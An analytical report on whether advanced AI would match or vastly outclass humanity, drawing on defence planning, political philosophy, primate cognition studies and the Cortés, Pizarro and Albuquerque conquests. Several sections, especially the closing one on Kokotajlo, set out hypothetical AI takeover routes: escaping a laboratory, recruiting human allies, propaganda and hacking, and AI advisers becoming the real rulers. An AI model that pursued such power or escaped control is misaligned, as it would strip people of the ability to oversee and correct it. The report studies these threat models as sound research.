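# Would advanced AI be humanity's peer or vastly outclass it? Capability gaps and the balance of power

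## What it means to be a peer, and why equality has mattered for power

A balance of power exists where several parties are strong enough that none can impose its will on all the rest. Individuals, factions and states have lived under such balances for much of recorded history, and the balance has restrained many who did not want to be restrained. Researchers disagree about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would affect this balance. AI systems that pursue their own goals, or a government or company that controls advanced AI, might become one more strong party among several, or might become so capable that nobody could hold them in check, even if everyone else worked together.

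Whether advanced AI would be a peer or vastly superior matters because people already know how to live alongside a peer. They can deter it by threatening harm, bargain with it by withholding things it wants, and outvote it where it has accepted common rules. These methods work because a peer that refused to go along would risk a fight it might lose. A party that vastly outclasses the rest need not accept any of this. It may keep its promises anyway, but then only its own aims protect everyone else. If that party were an AI, people's safety would depend almost entirely on alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that match those of the people who build and use them. A failure of alignment would be grave even in a peer, but people could still fight it and perhaps correct the problem, whereas with a vastly superior AI they might not get a second attempt.

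### What makes a rival a peer

"Peer competitor" is a term from American defence planning that came into use after the Cold War. *The Emergence of Peer Competitors* (Szayna, Byman and colleagues, 2001), a study from the research organisation RAND, called the possible rise of such a rival probably the most important long-term planning challenge for the US Department of Defense. According to a draft Wikipedia article, RAND defines a peer competitor as a state or group of challengers with the power and motivation to confront the United States globally, over a sustained period, and to a degree that leaves the outcome of a conflict in doubt even if the United States marshals its resources effectively and in time. The study explains the term under headings that follow the same order: power, motivations, global scale and outcome in doubt. Other analysts use a lower threshold and count a state as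 a peer if it could dominate Europe or Asia, or defeat American forces in its own region.

In general, a peer competitor is a rival strong enough that the outcome of a sustained conflict with it is in doubt. Ability and motive are separate. American planners do not call Britain or France peer competitors, because both are allies. Similarly, one can ask how an AI would fare in a conflict with humanity without first settling whether it would want one.

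The definition also depends on how a conflict would end rather than on a count of weapons or anything else, which is an advantage because nobody has a good way to add up power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes power as the foundational concept of international relations, but one that is very difficult to put into practice because it has so many dimensions, so scholars have relied on proxy aggregates. AI presents a similar problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI capability cannot be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that assessments of it are often far off.

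A party can fall short of being a peer and still be too dangerous to attack. Dobbins, Shatz and Wyne (2018), in *Russia Is a Rogue, Not a Peer*, judged that China was a peer of the United States and that Russia, though well armed, was neither a peer nor a near-peer. Yet Russia had enough nuclear weapons to devastate the United States, so no American government could disregard it. Being able to win is therefore a different threshold from being able to make the other side's victory not worth having. People facing a stronger AI might lose the first ability but keep the second, which would leave them with considerable bargaining power.

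In a RAND study, Szayna and colleagues modelled how a hegemon, the dominant global power, deals with a "proto-peer", a state that could become its peer. The hegemon can conciliate, co-opt, constrain or compete. If it is too confrontational, it may make an enemy of a state that could have stayed neutral, and if it is too conciliatory, it may speed the growth of a competitor. Human institutions are now in something like the hegemon's position towards AI, and governments face a similar dilemma when they debate how tightly to restrict it. But the study concerned a rival that becomes the hegemon's equal, while the debate about AI is over whether it would go on to surpass humans.

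### Hobbes, Hume and Madison on equality

The idea that rough equality restrains power is much older than defence planning. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people differ in strength and wit, but never by enough to make anyone safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought this equality leads to war, since everyone has an equal hope of getting what they want. It also gives everyone a reason to accept a common government, since nobody can expect to win that war. Later in the book, he wrote that if there had been a man of irresistible power, there would have been no reason for that man not to rule all the others at his own discretion.

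Hobbes's premise relied on the vulnerability of human bodies, since everybody sleeps and a cook can poison a king. An AI system that runs as many copies in many data centres has no comparable weak moment, although it needs electricity, chips and, for the present, people to maintain them. Confederacy is the more promising of Hobbes's two routes. Political scientists call it balancing, where weaker parties join forces, or arm themselves, to restrain a stronger one. Balancing requires the weaker parties to see the danger while they can still do something about it, and to agree.

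In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species that lived among us and was rational, but so weak in body and mind that it was "incapable of all resistance" and could never make us feel its resentment. He argued that our humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and they could own nothing that we chose to take. He thought rules of justice exist because they are useful to parties who must live together on terms of some equality, so they would serve no purpose where one side has absolute command.

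If AI vastly outclassed humanity, people would be in the position of Hume's weaker species. Many philosophers would answer that rational beings have rights however feeble they are. That may well be correct, but it is a claim about how the stronger party ought to behave, and Hume's passage is more worrying as a prediction of how it would behave. As an example, Hume wrote that their superiority over the native peoples of the Americas had tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in this relation and to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. A stronger party can treat a weaker one gently, but the weaker one has no means of insisting on it.

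In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison argued that written limits on each branch of government would not be enough. Officials in each branch also needed the legal means and personal motives to resist the others, so that ambition would "be made to counteract ambition". Madison saw that the branches could not be equally strong, because the legislature predominates in a republic. His remedy was to divide it into two houses elected in different ways. This matters for AI because it suggests that weaker parties may be able to address inequality by splitting the stronger party, without becoming stronger themselves. This works only if the pieces compete and somebody divides the stronger party before it can prevent the division.

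Equality does not guarantee peace. A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that an even distribution of capabilities makes war between groups of states more likely, and that peace is safest when the satisfied countries are clearly stronger than the dissatisfied ones. In his theory, the danger comes when a rising challenger catches up with the leader. Defenders of balance are partly concerned with a different question, which is whether each side has a say in how disputes end. Equals have that say, even if they may fight more often. When one power is unchallengeable, the quality of the peace depends on that power's intentions, so people who expect to be on the weaker side can take little comfort from Organski's theory.

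Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh apply the republican tradition to AI in *Bounding Superpowers* (2024) and treat the control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a problem of public safety and constitutional design. In an earlier book, *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney argued that people are equally insecure under anarchy, where nobody rules, and hierarchy, where somebody rules without limits. Republics, he wrote, protect them from both by having powers restrain one another. In similar terms, Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could turn international anarchy into hierarchy, and that if the AI escaped human control, "it might itself become the hierarch".

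The republican approach usefully covers both human misuse and machine misbehaviour, since a check that works against only one of them can be evaded through the other. Its difficulty is that Madison's officials were all humans of about the same ability. A court can restrain a president because other people, some of them armed, will act on its rulings. If the party under restraint could outwit or overpower all of those people, the constitution would hold only as long as that party chose to obey it.

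### Speed, numbers and quality

A capability gap is the difference in what two parties can achieve with the same resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms such a gap could take.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom calculated that a mind running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To such a mind, a cup that takes half a second to fall from a table would seem to take nearly an hour and a half. The advantage is limited because faster thinking does not speed up physical events.

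Collective superintelligence consists of a very large number of lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. None of them needs to be cleverer than a capable person. Companies and scientific communities already work this way, and they do best on problems that people can divide into parts and solve at the same time.

Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than elephants or chimpanzees. It could have thoughts that no number of human-level minds would reach in any reasonable time. This form of superintelligence is the hardest to reason about because no example exists above the human level. We do not know how much improvement is possible beyond the best human performance, and the answer may differ greatly from one task to another.

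Bostrom argued that speed, collective and quality superintelligence are equivalent in the long run, since an AI with any one of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. But a conflict may be over before that happens. A large, fast workforce of ordinary ability poses different dangers from a single mind whose insights nobody else can follow, and different defences would work against each.

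### Better than one expert, an institution or everyone

People who say that an AI is "smarter than humans" may be making any of three comparisons, and arguments about AI and power often shift between them. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues report in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026) that experts use "superintelligence" both for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain and for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Rendall and colleagues make the third comparison, suggesting that superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

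The easiest standard to meet is outclassing one expert. Most published comparisons of AI with people use this standard because it can be tested in a contest. When an OpenAI model took second place at the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals, a programming competition that Amadori and colleagues cite, it beat all but one of the human contestants on that set of problems. An AI could meet this standard in every field and still be one very able participant in a world with many others.

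Outclassing an institution is harder than outclassing a person. No single engineer can design and build an airliner, but a manufacturer can, because it has thousands of specialists, suppliers, test records and procedures for catching mistakes. Institutions also have resources other than intelligence, such as money, buildings and legal authority. An AI that could outperform each of a ministry's officials at their own job might still lose to the ministry as a whole. But a large group of AI systems might beat the ministry even if none of them were better than its best official.

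The most demanding standard is all of humanity with its tools, including armies, factories, power stations, the off switches of data centres and whatever AI systems remain under human control. This standard rises as AI improves, so an AI that could have defeated the humanity of 2020 would not necessarily defeat a humanity equipped with AI nearly as good. But the standard also overstates humanity's strength, because humanity has hardly ever acted as one. If an AI that sought power could find human allies or act before most people noticed, it would face only the part of humanity that managed to balance against it.

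Only this last comparison is directly about whether the balance of power would survive. Evidence from the other two can support a conclusion about that, but only through further steps of inference, and much of the disagreement is over those steps.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A lead over all others combined is a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough to prevail over them and to keep that position. Amadori and colleagues define the term as strategic superiority sufficient for overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. An earlier version of their paper (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a more extreme wording, "complete world domination". It also quotes Bostrom's related notion of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

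By this definition, a party that won a war but could not then govern would not have a decisive strategic advantage, nor would one that held a commanding lead for only a few years before its rivals caught up. Superintelligence is not by definition a decisive strategic advantage either, because it is a level of ability, while the advantage is a position relative to everyone else. If several rivals reached superintelligence in the same month, perhaps none of them would have the advantage, though people without any superintelligence on their side could still be badly placed.

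The holder of such an advantage might be a state, a company, a small group inside either, or an AI system. Amadori and colleagues note that whoever controlled a superintelligence might be able to subvert any existing political or military authority, and would be insulated from checks and balances. A country that gained such an advantage over its rivals could therefore lose its own constitutional government. Whether any state could gain one is disputed, and the closest historical test is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

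### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would think so much better than humans that humanity would have almost no chance in a conflict with it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that even AI systems of about human ability would be dangerous enough in very large numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that intelligence alone does not confer it. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that nobody had shown that AI agents would be radically superior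 to people working together with the help of other machines.

Several objections to the idea that AI would have an overwhelming advantage concern what happens after a capability exists. A capability can spread from the party that had it first to its rivals and to defenders, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Adoption, the use of a technology in the daily work of firms, governments and households, has often been slow. A bottleneck is a step that more or faster thinking cannot speed up, such as running a clinical trial or building a factory, and it sets the pace of the whole process. These objections are weaker if the lead opens very quickly and stronger if the leader needs years of cooperation from the rest of the world.

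This report tests the claims and the objections against ten cases. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but enormously different power, so comparing them is evidence about how much power a modest difference in minds can produce. The conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque show what small forces with a limited lead could do to much larger societies, and how much they depended on local allies. By contrast, the United States did not turn the very large military lead from its nuclear monopoly into dominance. Chess games in which the engine starts with fewer pieces can be used to measure how much material a gap in skill can replace. Persuasion and forecasting are included because they are the two fields in which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would gain little over trained people.

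The projected advantages are harder to test. One is number and speed, since it is hard to say what millions of fast copies could accomplish before they had to wait for the physical world. The other is AI research done by AI systems, which might open the gap too suddenly for the spread of AI or the balancing of power to close it. AI already in use provides more direct evidence. The record of AI hacking in 2026 bears on how long a lead lasts and who gets to use it. The experience of firms and governments bears on whether slow adoption limits AI's power or people are just handing power over gradually. The remaining case covers proposals for legal rights, trade and competition among AIs, which matter most if people are not AI's equals and need some other reason for a stronger party to leave them alone.

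## Humans and chimpanzees: does a small difference in minds give a large difference in power?

Chimpanzees are one of humanity's two closest living relatives, and the two lineages separated about 6 million years ago. Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?* (2023) points out that chimpanzees are stronger and faster than people. Yet wild chimpanzees now survive only where people leave them enough forest, and they couldn't change this even by working together. Many arguments that AI would vastly outclass humanity start from this comparison, because a difference between minds seems to have given one species power over another's survival.

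### The argument step by step

Human and chimpanzee brains differ much less than the two species' outcomes do. A textbook figure from Macmillan shows a chimpanzee's brain as a bit more than one-third the size of a human's. It also gives encephalization quotients (brain size relative to that expected for an animal's body size) of 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.0 for humans.

Yudkowsky has used the comparison for years, and he and Soares titled the first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Humanity's Special Power". He argued for it at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). François Chollet, who created the Keras software for deep learning, had complained that some people treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their environment.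 Yudkowsky answered that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains, but they have the same basic parts.
2. This modest difference gave humans control over what happens to chimpanzees, who have no comparable hold on humans.
3. Intelligence does not stop at the human level.
4. A mind as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees would therefore control what happens to humans.

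For the third step, MIRI's *The Problem* points to accidents of human biology. The birth canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking upright, which limited how large human brains could grow. Engineers can sometimes give an AI system ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

Yudkowsky also suggested that a weaker party might see a stronger one's plan and still not understand what it was for. Somebody in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner, for example, could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans is similar to the one between people in 1517 and people today, but much larger.

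However, this example partly undermines the argument. People in 1517 had the same brains as people today but lacked five centuries of discoveries. The same objection applies to a comparison in *The Problem*, where MIRI expects a superintelligence to defeat humanity for the same reason a 21st-century military would defeat an 11th-century one. The soldiers in those two armies would be equally intelligent.

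### The hidden premise

The fourth step relies on an unstated premise that human power comes from the intelligence of individual humans. If it does, anything cleverer than a person should be able to gain more power than people have. But if human power comes from what many people have learned, saved and passed on, a machine as clever as one person has matched only a tiny part of what makes humanity powerful.

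Yudkowsky thought this distinction mattered little. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, he wrote that it hardly matters whether a system consists of a hundred agents or one, as long as it looks from the outside as if it pursues goals coherently. That seems right about the effects of an existing system, but it leaves open how capable a system must be to outclass humanity. The answer depends heavily on whether the system is compared with a person or a civilisation.

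Comparisons among other animals give little support to the idea that a small difference in minds gives a large difference in power. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that the analogy rests on a single case. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees do not reshape their surroundings to prevent it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that elephants have not in any sense prevailed over gnats. So there seems to be no general rule that the cleverer animal dominates. Humans may instead have crossed some qualitative divide, in which case the analogy is worrying only if there is another divide above us, and nobody knows whether there is.

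### Power came late

If bigger brains had been enough to make humans powerful, human power should have grown as brains did. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, points out that the large leap in human abilities came long after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, but people have farmed for only about 12,000 and written for about 5,000. David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, argues in *Better without AI* (2023) that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks the dramatic gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from greater innate intelligence.

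Chapman probably overstates the first part. Long before farming, people cooked their food, made clothes and settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. But humans became able to clear a whole region's forests much more recently, and their brains did not grow in the meantime.

The best-known explanation of how human power grew is cumulative culture, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Humans copy each other well enough that a useful technique outlives its inventor, and later generations can add to it. A reader's summary in the discussion under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes a feedback loop in which processing food allowed stomachs to shrink and brains to grow, and bigger brains supported more culture. Henrich's evidence includes European explorers who could not survive in places where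 local hunter-gatherers lived well, and isolated peoples who lost the ability to make boats when their populations became too small. Chimpanzees also outperform people on some tests of working memory.

Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can also coordinate better with other people, because he has banks and instant messages while Alice has only an occasional meeting of several tribes. Much of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. Grace infers that an AI with human-level intelligence and no access to this inheritance would do little better than Alice.

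Grace applies similar reasoning to geniuses in modern societies. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. She thinks that a somewhat superhuman AI could greatly reduce the effort that a particular piece of research requires, but could not overtake humanity across many fields by itself. In her view, people who expect such an AI to invent better weapons than a Manhattan Project could are comparing it with a person instead of a society, an error she puts at a factor of about a hundred thousand.

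Grace allows an exception. If no mathematician can solve problems above a certain difficulty, humanity as a whole cannot solve them either, and an AI slightly better than the best mathematician is ahead of humanity. The von Neumann example therefore applies best to work that people can divide up, such as enriching uranium, and less well to a single insight that nobody else would have had. It is hard to say how much of military or political strategy depends on such insights.

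### Testing apes and young children

The cultural account can be tested on small children, who have human brains but have not yet absorbed much human knowledge. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested it against the view that humans simply have more general intelligence, in which case children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans instead have special skills for learning from others, and acquire most of their other abilities through those skills, young children should be about as good as apes at dealing with objects and much better at dealing with other minds.

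The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities, and understanding causes and tools. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating, and working out what somebody else could see or was trying to do. The percentages of correct responses were:

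| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, although chimpanzees were far better at using a stick to reach a reward (74% versus 23%). The biggest gap was in social learning. According to the news report *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), apes bit a tube and tried to break it to get the food inside, while children copied the experimenter.

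Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly supported the cultural hypothesis and gave no support to the general one. However, they noted that the children did better on the causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool. The distinctive human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts.

These results are good evidence that humans have an unusual early talent for learning from others, but weaker evidence that humans have no general advantage. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers, so equal physical scores do not show that adults of the two species would be equal without culture. Much of the social gap also comes from only three social-learning trials. Without them, the children would average about 69% on the social tasks and the chimpanzees about 49%.

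The tasks may also be poor at measuring general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) makes a similar claim about ravens. All these animals may have about the same general intelligence, but if the tasks measure it poorly, we should not conclude much from the tie between children and chimpanzees.

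Even if the cultural hypothesis is entirely correct, the difference in minds still matters. The apes in the experiment had grown up in close contact with humans but did not pick up human culture. Something about human brains makes it possible to pick up culture, and that difference may be fairly small. This leaves a weaker version of the chimpanzee argument, in which a modest mental difference can lead to enormous power by allowing a species to accumulate knowledge, though for humans this took a very long time. Grace doubts that even this tells us much about AI, because there is no particular reason to expect AI researchers to find an equally powerful improvement just as their systems pass the human level.

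### What AI would inherit

AI systems do not have to start where Alice did, because they learn from a large part of what humans have written, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Grace's best guess is that AI would easily beat humans at extracting information from this stock of knowledge and at coordinating, so the cultural account may leave AI in an even better position than the individual account does. Clearer Thinking does not need the hidden premise for its version of the analogy, because it attributes human power to intelligence, learning and coordination together and asks what would happen if AI exceeded us in all three.

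AI would also be better than humans at keeping what it learned. One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that it takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert from scratch, whereas an AI might copy itself in minutes. The copy would have all the original's skills, and neither would lose them to old age.

Chollet denies that intelligence can be separated from its surroundings in this way. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes him as writing that human intelligence is largely contained in our civilisation rather than our brains. Chollet has also argued that feral children, who grow up without human culture, never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, replied that children could evolve to depend on culture because it was always there, and that this does not show that every mind must depend on it. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned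 the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and reached a vastly superhuman level in three days. He added that human civilisation also had to teach itself.

AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without the inherited knowledge that human experts need. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play an enormous number of games and get the result of each one immediately. In medicine or politics, feedback is slower and much harder to interpret. MIRI accepts that repeated testing would slow down even a very fast civilisation, although it expects clever planners to need fewer tests.

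Much human knowledge is also unwritten. People learn habits and crafts from each other, and a factory lets its owner use know-how that nobody has written down. As Grace points out, what a person can do with shared knowledge also depends on whether others employ them, listen to them and recognise their rights. People could withhold all of this from AI. If they do not pay AI systems for their work, the proceeds will go to the systems' owners.

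Grace expects AI systems to add their discoveries to the knowledge that everyone shares, for the same reason that a household sells its labour instead of developing its own technology. This is plausible for a single system of roughly human ability, but less convincing for a large population of systems that exchange what they learn within minutes. Such a population would be more like a society than a household, and might gain much more by keeping its discoveries to itself. Whether people could still restrain it might depend mainly on how much of its knowledge reached them.

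Another reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that AI cannot be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates culture or does not, and the only remaining difference is speed. Vinding similarly argues that chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science, while humans have the concepts to understand any future intelligence in physical and computational terms. Both may be right that there is no second divide like the one between chimpanzees and humans. But understanding how a mind works in general is not enough to anticipate its plans, and a difference in speed could be enough for AI to outclass us. If AI systems made five centuries' worth of discoveries in a few years and kept them private, we would be as far behind them as the people of 1517 were behind us today, even if their minds did not differ in kind from ours.

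### What intelligence wins among people

Grace also questions whether intelligence is a great advantage once everyone has access to the same culture. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are somewhat but not radically cleverer than the public, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Chollet, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), similarly sees no evidence that a scientist with an IQ of 170 is likely to have more impact than one with an IQ of 130, and notes that Richard Feynman reported a score of 126.

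Chollet's examples are weak evidence. About one person in twelve has an IQ between 120 and 140, while he estimates that only 50,000 people alive have an IQ of 170 or more. The first group is more than ten thousand times as large, so it would produce most of the great scientists even if each member of the second group were a thousand times more likely to become one.

A common objection to evidence of this kind is that all humans are nearly the same. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) reports Yudkowsky's view that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial next to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If he is right, we can learn little about a mind far outside the human range from comparing people's earnings.

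Grace replies that the human range is often wide. In chess, she puts the difference between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. The difference between amateur and random play may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points. Computers also took about four decades to go from amateur to world champion level, though a narrow human range would suggest a much quicker passage.

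This is a good answer to the claim that people barely differ, but it does not support Grace's other claim, that intelligence gives little advantage. A chess player rated 2,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Skill is decisive in chess because the players start with equal forces and nobody else can intervene. Intelligence has less effect on income because clever people depend on employers and customers, and the law stops them from taking what their neighbours have. Grace's figures show that intelligence gives only a modest advantage among people who need each other and live under common rules. An AI that could ignore those rules would not face the same limits.

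An advanced AI might still lack other advantages that matter in a conflict. Grace lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness, and says she knows of no reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence would eventually outweigh all of these. Threats can also work against a more intelligent opponent. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, a driver who has visibly committed to going straight can beat a more intelligent rival who would rather swerve than die.

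Wars between human societies come closer than the examples of chimpanzees and high earners to separating the effect of intelligence from that of accumulated knowledge in a fight. The people on both sides had the same kind of brain and differed mainly in their weapons, experience and allies.

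## Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque: conquest by small forces with a modest lead

In the early sixteenth century, three small European forces defeated societies many times their size. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro captured and killed the ruler of the Inca empire in the Andes, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that let Portugal prey on the trade of the Indian Ocean. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that if a few hundred men with a moderate lead could overthrow an empire of millions, an AI might be able to take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined.

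### The three conquests

Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. That November he entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, an island city of more than 200,000 people, as a guest of the emperor Moctezuma. Cortés wrote that he took the emperor prisoner within a week and ruled through him for months. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, finds this hard to believe, since the Spaniards depended on the city for food. She dates Moctezuma's capture to about April 1520, when a larger Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés for leaving Cuba without the governor's permission. He defeated the newcomers and recruited the survivors, but the capital then rose against him. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards died escaping the city, along with at least a thousand of their allies from the city-state of Tlaxcala.

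Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan in 1521. The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, puts Cortés's army at 904 Europeans and some 75,000 indigenous allies, with 13 small armed galleys to control the lake around the city. The city fell after a three-month siege.

Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532, as a civil war was ending. According to Hoffman, he had 167 men and no local allies, yet he surprised an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the emperor Atahualpa. He extorted 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, and executed Atahualpa the next year. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, 190 Spaniards and their Andean allies held the city of Cuzco for a year against an army of over 100,000. The Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572.

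Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. At Malacca the defenders had almost twenty times his numbers, and his men used pikes to turn back war elephants. He failed to take Aden in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz until 1515, so Kokotajlo is too generous when he writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan to control the Indian Ocean's strategic ports by 1513.

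### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo used the conquistadors to challenge a simple model of conquest, in which an AI that escaped from a laboratory with hardly any money or equipment would need godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world. The conquistadors also began with a tiny share of the world's resources. They knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves (fellow Spaniards eventually murdered Pizarro).

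The invaders had better technology than their opponents, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough. He does not think 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He guesses that the missing factor was "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which the invaders owed to experience. The Portuguese had been capturing ports around Africa for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with anyone like the Spanish.

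By analogy, an AI might need only somewhat better software for drones, hacking, intelligence analysis and propaganda, and somewhat better judgement about people. However, AI systems have no experience of conquest, while humans have thousands of years of it. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for less experience. That may be right, but we cannot confirm it from these conquests, because neither side was more intelligent than the other.

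Three famous successes are also a biased sample. Kokotajlo responds that he started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and only then discovered Albuquerque. This is some evidence of a pattern, but anyone who searches for conquerors will mostly find people who won. Asked about failed conquistadors after a talk, he could recall perhaps a dozen parties that had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

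### How much smallpox explains

Matthew Barnett, one of the essay's early critics, argued that disease explained the American conquests much better than technology or cunning did. Smallpox and other Old World infections eventually killed most of the indigenous population, while many Europeans were immune. If disease was the main cause, the lesson for AI would be about engineered pandemics, and the conquests would be weak evidence of what a small lead can achieve.

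Kokotajlo pointed out that disease did not help Albuquerque. He also argued that even if disease had destroyed nine-tenths of Aztec and Inca strength, the Spaniards would still have faced far larger societies. His claim would then be that a small force beat a society 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000 times. Barnett replied that power does not fall in proportion to population, because a state that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command.

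The historical evidence mostly supports Kokotajlo on this point. The worst population losses took decades, and Hoffman attributes many of them to the conquest itself, which drove people from their homes and subjected them to forced labour. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only at the end of 1520. It killed the new emperor, but it also killed Cortés's allies, and enough Aztec warriors survived to make the siege long and bitter. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the previous emperor and helped start the civil war, but Hoffman reports doubts that it was smallpox.

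The order of events in Mexico does not fully support either side of this argument. Cortés reached the capital, seized its ruler and made his most important alliance before smallpox struck, so disease cannot explain those successes. But the only time he tried to hold Tenochtitlan against a healthy population, the inhabitants drove him out, and nobody can know whether his second attempt would have succeeded without the epidemic.

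In response to critics, Kokotajlo added the caveat that such takeovers are possible "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew it after reading three histories of the period. The caveat still seems right for the two American cases, but it is weak, because civil wars and succession crises are common even without epidemics.

### Who did the fighting

About 99 percent of Cortés's soldiers in the final campaign were indigenous, so some historians dispute the idea that a few hundred Spaniards conquered Mexico. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Matthew Restall renames the conquest "the Spanish-Aztec War" and treats the Spaniards as one small, politically astute faction among the many that united against the Aztecs.

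In his June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo accepted the facts and made them part of his theory. He described military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. A conqueror doesn't have to defeat everybody at once, because each victory attracts allies for the next battle, and former enemies may join too. He had earlier imagined a war between humans and other humans with AI advisers, rather than between humans and robots. By the end of it, the advisers were the real rulers of the winning side.

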